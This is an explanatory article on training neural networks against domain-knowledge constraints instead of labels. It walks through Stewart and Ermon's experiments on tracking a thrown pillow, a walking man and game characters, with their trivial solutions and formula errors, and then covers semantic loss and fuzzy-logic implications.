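# Training neural networks on constraints from domain knowledge instead of labelled examples, and how such constraints go wrong

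## What does it mean to train on constraints instead of labels?

Constraint-based training teaches a neural network a task using a rule that correct outputs must satisfy, instead of a correct output for each input. The rule may be a law of motion, a differential equation, a statement in logic, or a program that checks answers. Researchers use this approach when correct outputs are hard to collect but experts already know something general about them. For example, *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes a way to infer a detector's calibration settings from raw, unlabelled measurements by requiring the results to respect discrete physical constraints. A persistent difficulty with constraint-based training is that a network can satisfy the rule perfectly and still not do the task.

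A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the position of an object in it. Training means changing the weights so that the outputs improve. To do this, the designer needs a number, called the loss, that measures how bad the current outputs are. A computer works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this thousands of times.

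The loss usually compares each output with a label, the correct output for that input, supplied by a person or an instrument. A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them does not guarantee good outputs on new ones. Designers therefore add regularisation, which makes training favour certain functions (typically simpler ones) over others. Examples include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights.

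### Two objectives

Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, wrote ordinary training and constraint training as two versions of one minimisation problem. With regularisation included, ordinary training looks for the function f that makes

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + R(f)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, ℓ measures the gap between output and label, and R(f) is the regularisation term. Constraint training looks for the function that makes

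Σᵢ g(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + R(f)

as small as possible. The labels have gone. In their place stands g, a *constraint loss*, which measures how far the outputs violate a stated property and which a computer can calculate from the input and the network's own output.

The following example is adapted from Abu-Mostafa's *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992). Suppose the function to be learned is x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, and the designer knows only that it is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). A suitable constraint loss is (f(x) + f(−x))². If the network outputs 0.3 at x = 0.5 and −0.1 at x = −0.5, the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Computing this loss doesn't require the true value at 0.5, which is 0.125, so any x in the interval can serve as a training input.

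Oddness is a *necessary constraint*, meaning that every correct solution satisfies it, but wrong solutions may too, as −x³ and x do. The function that outputs 0 everywhere is also odd. It is a *trivial solution*, one that satisfies the constraint without using the input. The designer can exclude it by adding what Stewart and Ermon call a *sufficiency term*, an extra loss term that rules out wrong solutions the main constraint allows. Here, the term could reward outputs that vary from input to input, which would exclude constant functions. But −x³ varies exactly as much as x³, so this reward can't rule it out.

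The designer also has to decide how to impose the constraint. A *soft constraint* is a weighted penalty added to the loss, such as 10 × (f(x) + f(−x))² for a function f that should be odd. Training may leave this penalty above zero if doing so lowers other terms in the loss. *Cheap Thrills* (2026), which trains networks to solve optimisation problems such as running a power grid, notes that penalty methods do not guarantee that the final output obeys the constraint exactly. A *hard constraint* is built into the model so that no output can violate it. For example, if N is any network, then N(x) − N(−x) is odd whatever the weights are.

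Training can also combine constraints with labels. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) adds a constraint loss to a supervised one, or uses the constraint loss alone when only unlabelled data are available. *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026) trains first on a physics loss over unlabelled inputs and then on solved examples. Some work called "physics-guided" still uses labels. In *PhyNet*, Muralidhar, Bu and colleagues use simulated examples to train a network to predict the drag on particles in a fluid, and even their additional physics term compares average predictions with averages from the simulator.

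### Why satisfying a constraint is sometimes enough

Let S be the set of functions with zero constraint loss, and let f* be the correct function. A necessary constraint guarantees only that f* is in S. Let T be the set of functions that training is likely to reach, given the network's design, the regularisation, the starting weights and the training procedure. If training drives the constraint loss to zero, the learned function is in the overlap of S and T. The method is therefore reliable only if that overlap contains f* and any other functions in it differ from f* only in ways that don't matter.

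In the toy example, S and T overlap in many functions, because every odd function belongs to S and a network can easily learn many of them. The designer can shrink S by adding constraints or shrink T through the choice of network and regularisation, and in practice does some of both. Stewart and Ermon acknowledged that it takes some luck for the wrong functions in S to be either outside the chosen class of networks or "too strange to converge to in practice".

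Differential equations show both halves of the argument at work. One of the test problems in Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, a paper from 1998, asks for a function Ψ on the interval from 0 to 2 with

dΨ/dx + Ψ/5 = e^(−x/5) cos x.

The equation alone has infinitely many solutions, because e^(−x/5)(sin x + C) satisfies it for every number C. Adding the initial condition Ψ(0) = 0 forces C to be 0, which leaves exactly one function in S, so in theory the constraint is now sufficient to determine the answer.

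Training on a differential equation does not by itself determine what the network learns, because the loss is computed at only finitely many points. Lagaris and colleagues used ten, evenly spaced. For a problem with one input, their network of ten hidden units had thirty adjustable weights, and ten equations do not normally determine thirty weights. Many curves would satisfy the equation at the ten points but depart from the solution between them. Yet when they compared the trained network with the known solution at many other points, it was about as accurate there as at the ten. Evidently small smooth networks do not tend towards such curves. This is due to the network and its training, since the equation at ten points does not rule those curves out.

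Labels leave a similar gap, since infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of labelled points. Supervised training therefore also depends on which functions are in T. But a network that fits its labels is at least right on its training inputs, while a network with zero constraint loss can be wrong on all of them. Since nobody can list the members of T in advance, the only way to find out whether the trained network is right is to test it against correct answers. Stewart and Ermon trained without labels but still had to label images by hand to evaluate the network.

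### What it saves and what it costs

Constraints save work because a single constraint applies to every input, while each label applies to only one. Doubling the data doubles the labelling work but doesn't add to the work of writing g. Stewart and Ermon add that the same constraint can often be applied to a new dataset without modification.

Training on constraints requires expertise from the designer in place of labels. Stewart and Ermon say that choosing g and the extra terms is a form of supervision and can take a good deal of time. *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction*, a later paper from the same Stanford group (Ren, Stewart and colleagues, 2018), gives more specific difficulties. Writing constraints takes strong knowledge of the domain, and a new task may need new ones. Some properties can hardly be written as formulas at all. For example, hardly anyone could express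 in algebra whether a set of joint positions looks like a person walking, though anyone can see it. Ren and colleagues proposed learning the constraint from samples of realistic outputs, which need not correspond to particular inputs.

A method that uses no labels in its loss can still need them to tune the weights that balance one loss term against another. Abu-Mostafa called the choice of these weights "usually crucial to the quality of the solution". The obvious way to choose them is to try several settings and see which gives the most accurate network, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

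### Where the idea came from

Abu-Mostafa called a constraint a "hint" and defined it as a set of functions that includes the one to be learned. He introduced the idea in 1990, and Al-Mashouq and Reed (1991) adopted it in *Including Hints in Training Neural Nets*, arguing that hints reduce the space of solutions and so speed up learning. The 1992 paper turned it into a general recipe. For each hint, the designer chooses a way to generate test cases and an error to measure on each. For monotonicity, for example, a test case is a pair of inputs with x < x′, and the error is the squared difference between the network's outputs if they are in the wrong order and zero otherwise. Training then lowers a weighted sum of the average errors, with the labelled examples treated as one more hint. A review of the approach, *Hints* (1995), illustrates it with forecasts of the foreign-exchange markets, where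 the data are very noisy and any prior knowledge is useful.

Hints mostly supplemented labels, but Lagaris and colleagues trained without labels, since a differential equation already specifies what its solution must satisfy. They minimised the sum, over chosen points, of the squared residual, which is the amount by which the candidate solution fails to satisfy the equation at a point. They imposed the initial condition as a hard constraint. For a condition Ψ(0) = A, they wrote the candidate solution as A + x·N(x), where N is the network, so that it equals A at x = 0 whatever the weights. Much current work puts the condition in the loss instead. The physics loss in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, for example, is a weighted sum of squared violations of the equation, the initial conditions and the boundary conditions. Physics-informed neural networks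 (PINNs) are the best-known descendants of this line of work.

In language processing, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) used constraints to produce better labels, which is a less direct route than putting them in the loss. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, they trained a hidden Markov model, a simple probabilistic model of sequences and not a neural network, to pick out the author, title, date and other fields in a citation. They trained it first on a few labelled citations. Then they had it label a pool of unlabelled ones, subtracting a penalty from the score of a possible labelling for each violation of rules such as "the citation can only start with author or editor". They retrained the model on the results and repeated this process. With 20 labelled citations, it raised accuracy from 70.1% to between 79% and 80%.

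An unsupervised model that sorts words into unnamed categories, trained only to make the observed text probable, may learn categories that reflect irrelevant correlations instead of nouns and verbs. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) addressed this by defining a set Q of acceptable probability distributions over the outputs, for example those in which each sentence has at least one verb on average. They then penalised the model according to how far its own distribution lies from the nearest member of Q. If Q allows only one labelling of the data, this becomes ordinary supervised training. Constraint training and supervised training therefore differ only in how much the specification leaves open. Ganchev and colleagues also showed that the method of Chang and colleagues can be read as an approximation to theirs that keeps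 only the best labelling.

Stewart and Ermon brought these strands to deep networks working on raw images, and trained networks to track moving objects from equations of motion. They also pointed out that a celebrated system was already doing something similar. The deep Q-network, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play video games from the screen. It outputs a value for each possible action a, meant to be the total future reward to expect after taking it. No one knows those totals, so no one can supply them as labels. But correct values must satisfy the Bellman equation,

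f(xₜ)ₐ = rₜ + γ · max f(xₜ₊₁),

in which xₜ and xₜ₊₁ are successive states of the game, rₜ is the reward received in between, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over the actions available next. In Stewart and Ermon's reading, g is the gap between the two sides. The rewards act as weak labels, and they matter a great deal. In a game that never paid any, a value of zero everywhere would satisfy the equation, and the network would have a trivial solution.

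### How a specification can fail

Abu-Mostafa required that a perfect solution have zero error on every hint. He also distinguished the quality of the hints from the quality of the algorithm that uses them. Together, these points identify three ways constraint training can go wrong.

A specification may admit wrong solutions, as oddness does, and as the differential equation does without its initial condition. Abu-Mostafa measured the quality of hints by how reliably small errors on them predict a small error on the function itself, and both of these constraints predict it poorly. This failure is hard to notice during training because the loss falls to zero, as it would for a correct solution.

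A specification can also exclude correct solutions when its rules have exceptions. Chang and colleagues' second task was to find fields such as rent and size in apartment advertisements. One of their rules was that a new field can begin only after punctuation or a line break, which is true of most advertisements but not all. With 100 labelled advertisements, their model scored 76.3% without constraints, 78.7% with the constraints enforced absolutely, and 80.6% with a finite penalty for violations.

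Finally, training may not reach the solution even when the specification is right. Abu-Mostafa noted that the network may be unable to represent any function that satisfies every requirement at once, or that finding one may take more computation than is available. He also warned that training can make some error terms very small while making others worse. Lagaris and colleagues saw a mild case of training falling short on one of their harder problems, where the solution oscillates and the network was less accurate than on earlier problems. They attributed this to the network's size and said that using more than ten hidden units would improve the accuracy.

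When a trained network gives wrong outputs, a handful of labels is enough to tell these failures apart. The designer computes the constraint loss, including the sufficiency terms, for the network's outputs and for the correct ones. If the correct outputs have the lower loss, the specification favours the right solution but training has not reached it. If the losses are equal, the specification allows a wrong solution. If the wrong outputs have the lower loss, the specification penalises the right solution more than the wrong one. A small difference between the losses may only reflect measurement error in the labels.

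## How did a network learn to track objects from equations of motion?

Stewart and Ermon tried constraint training on three image tasks: finding the height of a pillow in flight, finding the position of a man walking past a camera, and recognising two video-game characters. For comparison, they also trained networks on labels for the first two tasks. The pillow task needed only the equation of motion. The walking man task needed two sufficiency terms, and the character task needed three, along with a change to the network's design. The paper won the Outstanding Paper Award at the 2017 AAAI conference, where it was published.

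### The pillow

Stewart and Ermon filmed 65 throws of a pillow with a stationary laptop webcam at ten frames a second. They used 40 throws for training, roughly 370 of the 602 images, and the other 25 for testing. The network took in one image at a time, shrunk to 56 × 56 pixels, and returned one number, meant to be the pillow's height. It was small, with three blocks of convolutional layers (which apply the same filters at every position in an image) followed by two ordinary layers. It started from random weights, so it had learned nothing from labelled images beforehand.

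The constraint applies to five consecutive frames at a time, but the network processes each frame separately. If it took in all five together, it could output the same parabola for every throw and satisfy the law of motion without using the images. Ren and colleagues, who later tracked a pendulum in a similar way, point out that separate predictions prevent the network from memorising the shape of the curve. The network receives no direct information about whether a frame is the first or the fifth, so its outputs can follow a parabola only if they depend on something in the picture.

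Stewart and Ermon write the height in frame i as

yᵢ = y₀ + v₀(iΔt) + a(iΔt)²,

where y₀ is the starting height, v₀ is the starting vertical speed, Δt is 0.1 seconds and a is −9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. (Textbooks have ½a in the last term, and the difference affects the scale of the outputs.) The pillow's mass does not appear, because gravity accelerates all objects equally. The starting height and speed vary from throw to throw and nobody measured them, so the loss has to test whether the outputs fit the formula for *some* values of y₀ and v₀. The calculation has three steps.

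1. Subtract the gravity term, a(iΔt)², from each of the five outputs. If the outputs obey the formula, this leaves y₀ + v₀(iΔt), which is a straight line.
2. Fit the closest straight line, by least squares, to the five numbers that remain.
3. Add up the distances between those five numbers and the line.

In symbols, let z be the list of five numbers left after the subtraction, and let A be a matrix with the row (iΔt, 1) for each frame. The fitted line is A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz, and the constraint loss is

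g = Σᵢ |zᵢ − (A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz)ᵢ|.

A computer can calculate all of this from the network's outputs and known constants.

Suppose the network ignores the images and outputs a height of 1 metre every time. The loss then works out as follows.

| Frame | Output | Gravity term | Output minus gravity term | Fitted line | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.098 | 1.098 | 0.902 | 0.196 |
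| 2 | 1 | −0.392 | 1.392 | 1.490 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.882 | 1.882 | 2.078 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.568 | 2.568 | 2.666 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 1 | −2.450 | 3.450 | 3.254 | 0.196 |

The distances add up to 0.784, which is 8 × 0.098. Any other constant gives the same total, because the fitted line moves up or down with it. To lower the loss, the network has to produce outputs that curve downwards over time, and compute each one from a single frame. The pillow is the obvious thing in these videos that accelerates downwards.

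Stewart and Ermon trained the network for 4,000 steps, using 16 five-frame sequences in each. To test it, they marked the pillow's height by hand in the images and computed the correlation between these labels and the network's outputs. Correlation is 100% when the outputs are an exact positive multiple of the labels plus a constant, and near zero when they are unrelated. The network scored 90.1% on images it had not seen in training. They estimated that random outputs would score 12.1%, and a network they trained on labels scored 94.5%.

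The gap between 90.1% and 94.5% may overstate how much worse the network performs when trained without labels. The labels are in pixels, because converting them to metres would require knowing the pillow's distance from the camera, but the gravity constraint is in metres. For the same real movement, a pillow far from the camera crosses fewer pixels than a near one, so the network trained on the constraint had to allow for distance, while the one trained on labels did not. Even perfect predictions in metres might not correlate perfectly with pixel labels from throws at different distances.

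Stewart and Ermon found it surprising that the constraint was sufficient, and describe the network as recovering the true height up to an additive constant. But the loss allows other solutions too. It involves fitting a line, so adding anything that changes at a steady rate doesn't affect it, and a pillow's horizontal position changes at a steady rate during a throw (ignoring air resistance). A network could therefore add any multiple of the horizontal position to the height and still have zero loss. It could also add a different constant for each throw. The correlation of 90.1% suggests that the trained network's output was fairly close to height alone. Stewart and Ermon did not test which features of the network or its regularisation kept training away from the other solutions.

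### A missing factor of one half

Under constant acceleration a, the height of an object after time t is y₀ + v₀t + ½at². With a = −9.8, the coefficient of t² should be −4.9. Stewart and Ermon's formula has −9.8, which describes an object accelerating at 19.6 m/s², twice the real rate. The same formula appears in their preprint. *Constraint based learning*, a set of slides on the same experiments, also omits the ½ but has a plus sign before the term.

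If the code used the printed formula, the network learned to output twice the true height. The height of a real pillow has a −4.9t² term, so doubling it gives the −9.8t² term that the constraint requires. Over five frames, the doubled heights have zero loss, while the true heights have a loss of 8 × 0.049 = 0.392, half the loss for predicting a constant height.

Correlation cannot detect this error, because doubling every output would leave the score at 90.1%. Labels in pixels could not have exposed it either, since they contain no information about metres. A tape measure would have exposed it by showing, for example, that the pillow rose by one metre while the outputs rose by two.

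The error doesn't undermine the claim that the network tracks the pillow, because the coefficient only sets the scale of the output. If the designer uses k times the correct coefficient, the function with zero loss is k times the height. A wrong frame rate has a similar effect. If the webcam took nine frames a second but the formula was written for ten, even the textbook version of the formula would give outputs about 19% too small.

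This also affects an idea for future work in the slides, which is to have the system guess the physics and then test whether training converges. For free fall, such a test could not find the strength of gravity, because training can in principle reach zero loss with any nonzero coefficient, such as −9.8 or −4.9, by learning heights on a different scale. Zero is the exception because it removes the gravity term, and a constant output then satisfies the constraint.

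### The walking man

A person walking across a room moves at roughly constant speed over short periods. The constraint is therefore the same as the pillow's but without the gravity term, so the network's outputs over five frames should lie on a straight line. Stewart and Ermon used an existing video dataset of 507 images from 11 walks in 6 scenes. They trained on the first half of each walk, using five spaced-out frames at a time, and tested on the second half. They used the same network and settings as for the pillow.

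A constant output has a loss of 0.784 under the gravity constraint and 0 here, since five equal numbers lie on a straight line. If the correct positions satisfy the constraint, so do the positions multiplied by any number λ and shifted by any number C. In the pillow task, gravity fixed λ because only one scale gave the right curvature. Here λ can take any value, and setting it to zero gives the trivial solution. Stewart and Ermon report that a network with no protection against this solution always converged to it. This makes sense because a network can output a constant by shrinking its last set of weights to zero, without learning anything about the images.

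The first repair was to reward the network for spreading out its outputs. Stewart and Ermon added a term equal to minus the standard deviation of the five outputs, so that more varied outputs would lower the loss. But doubling the outputs doubles their standard deviation, and a straight line stays straight when stretched. The reward therefore had no upper limit, and training could lower the loss forever by making the outputs larger. To stop this, they added a penalty for leaving the range from 0 to 10, equal to the largest amount by which any output exceeds 10 plus the largest amount by which any falls below 0. The complete loss is

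(distance from a straight line) − 0.6 × (standard deviation) + 0.8 × (range violation).

The following table gives this loss for several possible sets of outputs.

| Outputs over five frames | Distance from line | Spread term | Range term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 0 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |
| 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.12 |
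| −5, 0, 5, 10, 15 | 0 | −4.24 | 8.00 | 3.76 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 10 | −2.94 | 0 | 7.06 |

A straight line that fills the permitted range now has a lower loss than the constant, and stretching the line further raises the loss. Stewart and Ermon made the range weight larger than the spread weight to ensure this. Once a straight line fills the range, widening it by one unit lowers the spread term by about 0.21 but raises the range term by 0.8. The last row is what a network would output if it could tell only which half of the frame the man was in. Its outputs are more spread out than those of a straight line, but they are so far from straight that the total loss is the highest in the table.

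Another possible fix, which Stewart and Ermon mention but do not report trying, is to bring the outputs to a standard scale before measuring their distance from a line. Shrinking the outputs would then bring no benefit.

The table also shows that outputs that rise from 0 to 10 have the same loss as outputs that fall from 10 to 0. The loss therefore does not determine whether larger numbers mean left or right. A network that can recognise a scene from its background could even use larger numbers for left in one scene and for right in another.

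To allow for this, Stewart and Ermon found the scale factor and offset that best mapped the outputs onto the man's position in pixels, separately for each walk, and then measured the correlation, which was 95.4%. A negative scale factor turns a negative correlation into a positive one, so even meaningless outputs score fairly well on this measure. Stewart and Ermon report that random noise averages 45% over five predictions. In theory, the average absolute correlation for five normally distributed random numbers is similar, at 4/(3π), or about 42%.

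Even so, 95.4% is well above the level of noise, though it doesn't establish what the network was responding to. The position of a man walking at a steady speed forms a straight line over time, so anything in the image that changes steadily during a walk will correlate almost perfectly with his position once each walk is given its own scale and offset. The score therefore mainly tests whether the outputs still form straight lines on new frames. The network was probably following the man, since it saw one frame at a time and few other things in such videos would change steadily. But using a single scale and offset for all the walks in a scene would have been a stronger test. Stewart and Ermon say that their measure doesn't demonstrate a complete solution to object detection.

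A network trained on labels scored 99.8% on its training images but only 80.5% on the test images. Stewart and Ermon attribute this to overfitting on 11 walks, meaning that the network memorised its examples instead of learning to locate the man. They would expect a well-trained labelled network to score close to 100%, so the comparison is weak evidence that constraints can beat labels. They don't explain why the constraint-trained network, which had the same few walks to learn from, didn't overfit as badly. One possibility is that labels specify a particular number for every frame, which a network can memorise, while the constraint allows the network to output whichever straight lines are easiest to compute from the images.

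### Peach and Mario

The third experiment replaces the equation of motion with a rule of logic, and sequences of frames with single images. Each image contains up to four characters from Nintendo's Mario games: Peach, Mario, Yoshi and Bowser. Their appearance varies slightly through rotation and reflection. Yoshi and Bowser appear at random. Mario always appears when Peach does, but he can also appear without her.

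Stewart and Ermon trained two networks together without labels, one to detect whether Peach is in an image and the other to detect whether Mario is. The main constraint was that whenever the Peach network answers yes, the Mario network must too. This rules out only one of the four possible pairs of answers, and the networks can satisfy it trivially by both answering yes for every image.

Stewart and Ermon added three sufficiency terms. One penalises a network if its answer changes after a random flip of the image, which encourages it to respond to which characters are present and not to where they are. Another rewards each network for varying its answers across a batch of 16 images. The last is meant to spread the answers evenly over the three permitted pairs by raising their entropy. The terms had weights of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.95. Removing any one of them made training fail.

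The entropy term as printed would not do its job. For a given pair of answers, let p be the probability that the networks assign to that pair for one image, and let μ be the fraction of the batch for which that pair is the most probable. The printed term averages

(p − ⅓ + (⅓ − μ))²

over the batch. The two thirds cancel, leaving (p − μ)². If the networks are certain that the answer is yes to both questions for every image, then p and μ are both 1 for that pair and both 0 for the others, so the term is zero. Correct and confident answers on an evenly mixed batch would give a total of 0.67 over the three pairs. The printed term thus favours the trivial solution that it is supposed to prevent.

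Moving a bracket to give (p − (⅓ + ⅓ − μ))² fixes it. The target for p is then above one third when a pair is too rare and below one third when it is too common. The trivial solution now has a loss of 2.67, while the correct answers still have a loss of 0.67. Since training failed without the entropy term, the code presumably used a version that worked.

Even with a working entropy term, the loss allows a subtler mistake, which Stewart and Ermon identified. Suppose the Peach network is always right, but the Mario network outputs yes when Peach and Mario are both present *or both absent*. The table below compares these outputs with the correct ones, with the Peach network's output first in each pair. The last column shows another wrong solution, which the paper does not discuss.

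| Characters present | Correct answers | "Both or neither" | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no, no | no, yes | yes, yes |
| Mario only | no, yes | no, no | no, yes |
| Peach and Mario | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |

Under "both or neither", the Mario network is wrong on every image without Peach, but the forbidden pair (yes, no) never occurs, so the main constraint is satisfied. The entropy is also the same as for the correct answers, because it depends on how often the networks give each pair, not on which images get it. Solutions like this are early examples of what researchers now call reasoning shortcuts.

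Stewart and Ermon removed this solution by changing the networks instead of adding another loss term. Each network first reduces the image to a 7 × 7 grid, with 64 numbers in each cell. It then selects the cell whose numbers have the highest average and bases its answer on that cell alone, which is enough to recognise one character. If the Peach network answers yes, the Mario network cannot select any cell within two spaces of the one the Peach network used.

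To follow the "both or neither" rule, the Mario network would have to output yes when Mario appears with Peach and no when he appears without her. It could do this by looking at Peach whenever she was there, but it can no longer look at her part of the grid. In both cases it would be looking at Mario's cell, which contains much the same information whether or not Peach is there, so the network can't give two different answers.

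This repair does not seem to rule out the reversed rule in the last column. "If Peach is present, Mario is present" is logically equivalent to "if Mario is absent, Peach is absent". The first network could therefore learn to signal Mario's absence, and the second Peach's absence. Each would need to look for only one character. Flipping the image would not change their answers, and the answers would be as varied and evenly spread as the correct ones, so the total loss would be the same.

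Nevertheless, the trained networks correctly described all 128 test images. Stewart and Ermon did not train a network on labelled images for comparison. They also do not report how many training runs they made, so it is unclear whether something in the design favours answering yes when a character is present or whether the networks could equally well have learned the reversed rule. Finding out which rule a given pair of networks had learned would take a few labelled images, because the training loss cannot distinguish the two.

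### Beyond one object and a few hundred images

The videos contain 602 and 507 images, and the images of the characters are artificial. Stewart and Ermon call their experiments small and leave larger datasets as a challenge for future work. They also want a simpler way to choose sufficiency terms. The walking man and the game characters show why, since each fix addressed a particular wrong solution that somebody first had to notice. Some wrong solutions, such as outputting the same number for every frame, are easy to spot without labels. Others, such as "both or neither", can be found only by comparing the answers with the images.

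Stewart and Ermon also list images with several objects as a challenge. Suppose that two pillows are in the air at once. Each one's height satisfies the gravity constraint, up to scale, so the constraint does not determine which pillow the network should follow. The average of the two heights also satisfies it, because the average of two parabolas with the same curvature is a parabola with that curvature. A network could therefore reach zero loss by tracking a point midway between the pillows, where there may be no object.

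## How is a logical rule turned into a loss, and what does the translation change?

The main rule in the Peach and Mario experiment was the implication "P implies M", where the premise P is "Peach is present" and the conclusion M is "Mario is present".

A program can easily check whether a pair of yes-or-no answers obeys this rule, but a network can't learn from the result. If the network gives P a probability of p = 0.9 and M a probability of m = 0.2, the answers round to yes and no, which breaks the rule. Training relies on finding small changes that would help, but m = 0.21 still rounds to no, so the result of the check stays the same. The result can change only when a probability crosses 0.5. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so it doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

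The designer therefore has to replace the rule's true-or-false result with a formula that varies smoothly with p and m. Many formulas match the logic when p and m are exactly 0 or 1, but they give different results for values in between, where p and m lie for most of training.

### The probability that the rule holds

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed using the probability that the rule holds. Their *semantic loss* treats each output as the chance that a separate coin lands heads. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that the rule allows and takes minus the logarithm of the total. For a rule α over outputs with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

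L(α, p) = −log Σₓ Πᵢ qᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the combinations x that satisfy α, and qᵢ(x) is pᵢ if output i is true in x and 1 − pᵢ if it is false.

For "P implies M", the allowed combinations (neither character, Mario alone, or both) have probabilities (1 − p)(1 − m), (1 − p)m and pm. These add up to 1 − p(1 − m), so the loss is

−log(1 − p(1 − m)).

When p = m = 0.5, this is −log 0.75, or 0.288. It reaches zero only if p = 0 or m = 1.

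Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one, and a rule that fixes a single output must give the usual loss for a label. They proved that only this formula and its multiples satisfy all the axioms. Logically equivalent rules therefore always have the same loss, however the designer words them.

The first tests of the semantic loss used the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. A network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. Adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The labels exclude trivial solutions, such as answering "three" for every image, and the rule pushes the network to predict one class confidently for each unlabelled image. A simpler loss term that only rewards confident answers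 reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from rewarding confidence.

The logic matters more when the outputs must together form a valid answer. Xu and colleagues also trained a network on labelled examples to find the shortest path across a 4 × 4 grid, with one output for each edge. Without the semantic loss, the network got 85.9% of individual edges right, but only 7.0% of its answers were valid paths. Adding the loss raised the share of valid paths to 69.9% and the share of completely correct paths from 5.6% to 28.5%, though accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, to 83.1%.

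### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic offers another translation. It reads p as the degree to which a statement is true, and it replaces words such as "and" and "implies" with arithmetic. Logic Tensor Networks are a well-known system of this kind. One popular choice for "P implies M" is the Łukasiewicz implication,

min(1, 1 − p + m),

which equals 1, or fully true, whenever m is at least as large as p. When p = m = 0.5, it therefore provides no gradient, while the semantic loss is 0.288 and pushes on both predictions. The same rule gives two different training signals.

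The disagreement arises because p and m don't determine how often Peach appears without Mario. Suppose each appears in half of all images. If they always appear together, the rule is never broken. If Mario appears exactly when Peach is absent, the rule is broken half the time. If they appear independently, it is broken a quarter of the time. The Łukasiewicz formula gives the highest possible probability that the rule holds for a given p and m. Another fuzzy formula, the Kleene–Dienes implication, gives the lowest. The Reichenbach implication, 1 − p + pm, gives the probability when the predictions are independent, which is also the probability used in the semantic loss.

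This match fails when a statement occurs twice in a rule. "If Peach is present, Peach is present" is always true, so its semantic loss is zero. The Reichenbach formula gives 1 − p + p², which is 0.76 when p = 0.4 and rises as p moves towards 0. Training on this formula would therefore make the network more certain, even though the rule has no content. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to write the exactly-one rule in fuzzy logic. One wording had a truth value of 1 whatever the network's output, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave a useful signal.

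Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared many such formulas. They trained networks on MNIST with 1% of the images labelled, using rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". A network trained on the labels alone reached 95.2% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the networks trained with each of five implications, and the slopes of each formula at p = 0.6 and m = 0.3, where the rule is partly broken.

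| Implication | Formula | Truth at p = m = 0.5 | Push to lower p | Push to raise m | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − p + m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96.0% |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − p, m) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Reichenbach | 1 − p + pm | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 96.3% |
| Gödel | 1 if p ≤ m, otherwise m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90.5% |
| Goguen | 1 if p ≤ m, otherwise m/p | 1 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 93.6% |

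The Gödel and Goguen formulas did worse than using no rules. The Gödel formula has the same slope for m as the Łukasiewicz formula but never lowers the premise, p, which suggests that training needs to be able to lower it.

A rule also has to hold for many images at once, and the way the designer combines its truth values across images mattered more than the choice of implication. With 64 truth values to combine, the Łukasiewicz version of "and" gives no gradient unless their average exceeds 63/64, or about 98%. Using this version gave an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 96.3% for adding the logarithms of the truth values. The most accurate networks used operators from several fuzzy logics, but with mixed operators, logically equivalent rules may no longer have equal truth values.

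### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

A network can make "P implies M" true by raising m or by lowering p. The gradients of the semantic loss show which it will favour:

∂L/∂p = (1 − m) / (1 − p(1 − m))

∂L/∂m = −p / (1 − p(1 − m)).

At p = 0.2 and m = 0.5, these are about 0.56 and −0.22. Training moves each prediction against its gradient, so it pushes p down two and a half times as hard as it pushes m up. Adjusting the two probabilities directly, in small steps, until the loss was zero would lower p from 0.2 to 0 but raise m only from 0.50 to 0.54, so the network would have learned mainly that Peach is absent. The push on p is stronger whenever p + m is less than 1.

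Lowering a rule's premise instead of raising its conclusion can be correct. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of the rule that all ravens are black. When a network labels an object as a raven that isn't black, the object most likely isn't a raven, because the world contains far more non-black things than ravens. In their digit experiment, only 9% of the gradient from the Reichenbach formula went towards raising conclusions. Of the gradient that went towards lowering premises, 98% was in the right direction. That share is high because two random images both show a particular digit only about once in a hundred times. Lowering such a premise is therefore nearly always right, but it teaches the network little about what the digit looks like.

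The formula can also give odd results when the premise is likely. Van Krieken and colleagues consider a network that starts with scores of 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". Following the Reichenbach gradient could change these to about 0.3 and 1. The score for "black" rises because the object initially looked like a raven, but the network then scores it as unlikely to be one. They proposed a modified implication whose gradient is weaker where the rule already holds. With a basic training algorithm, it reached 97.3%.

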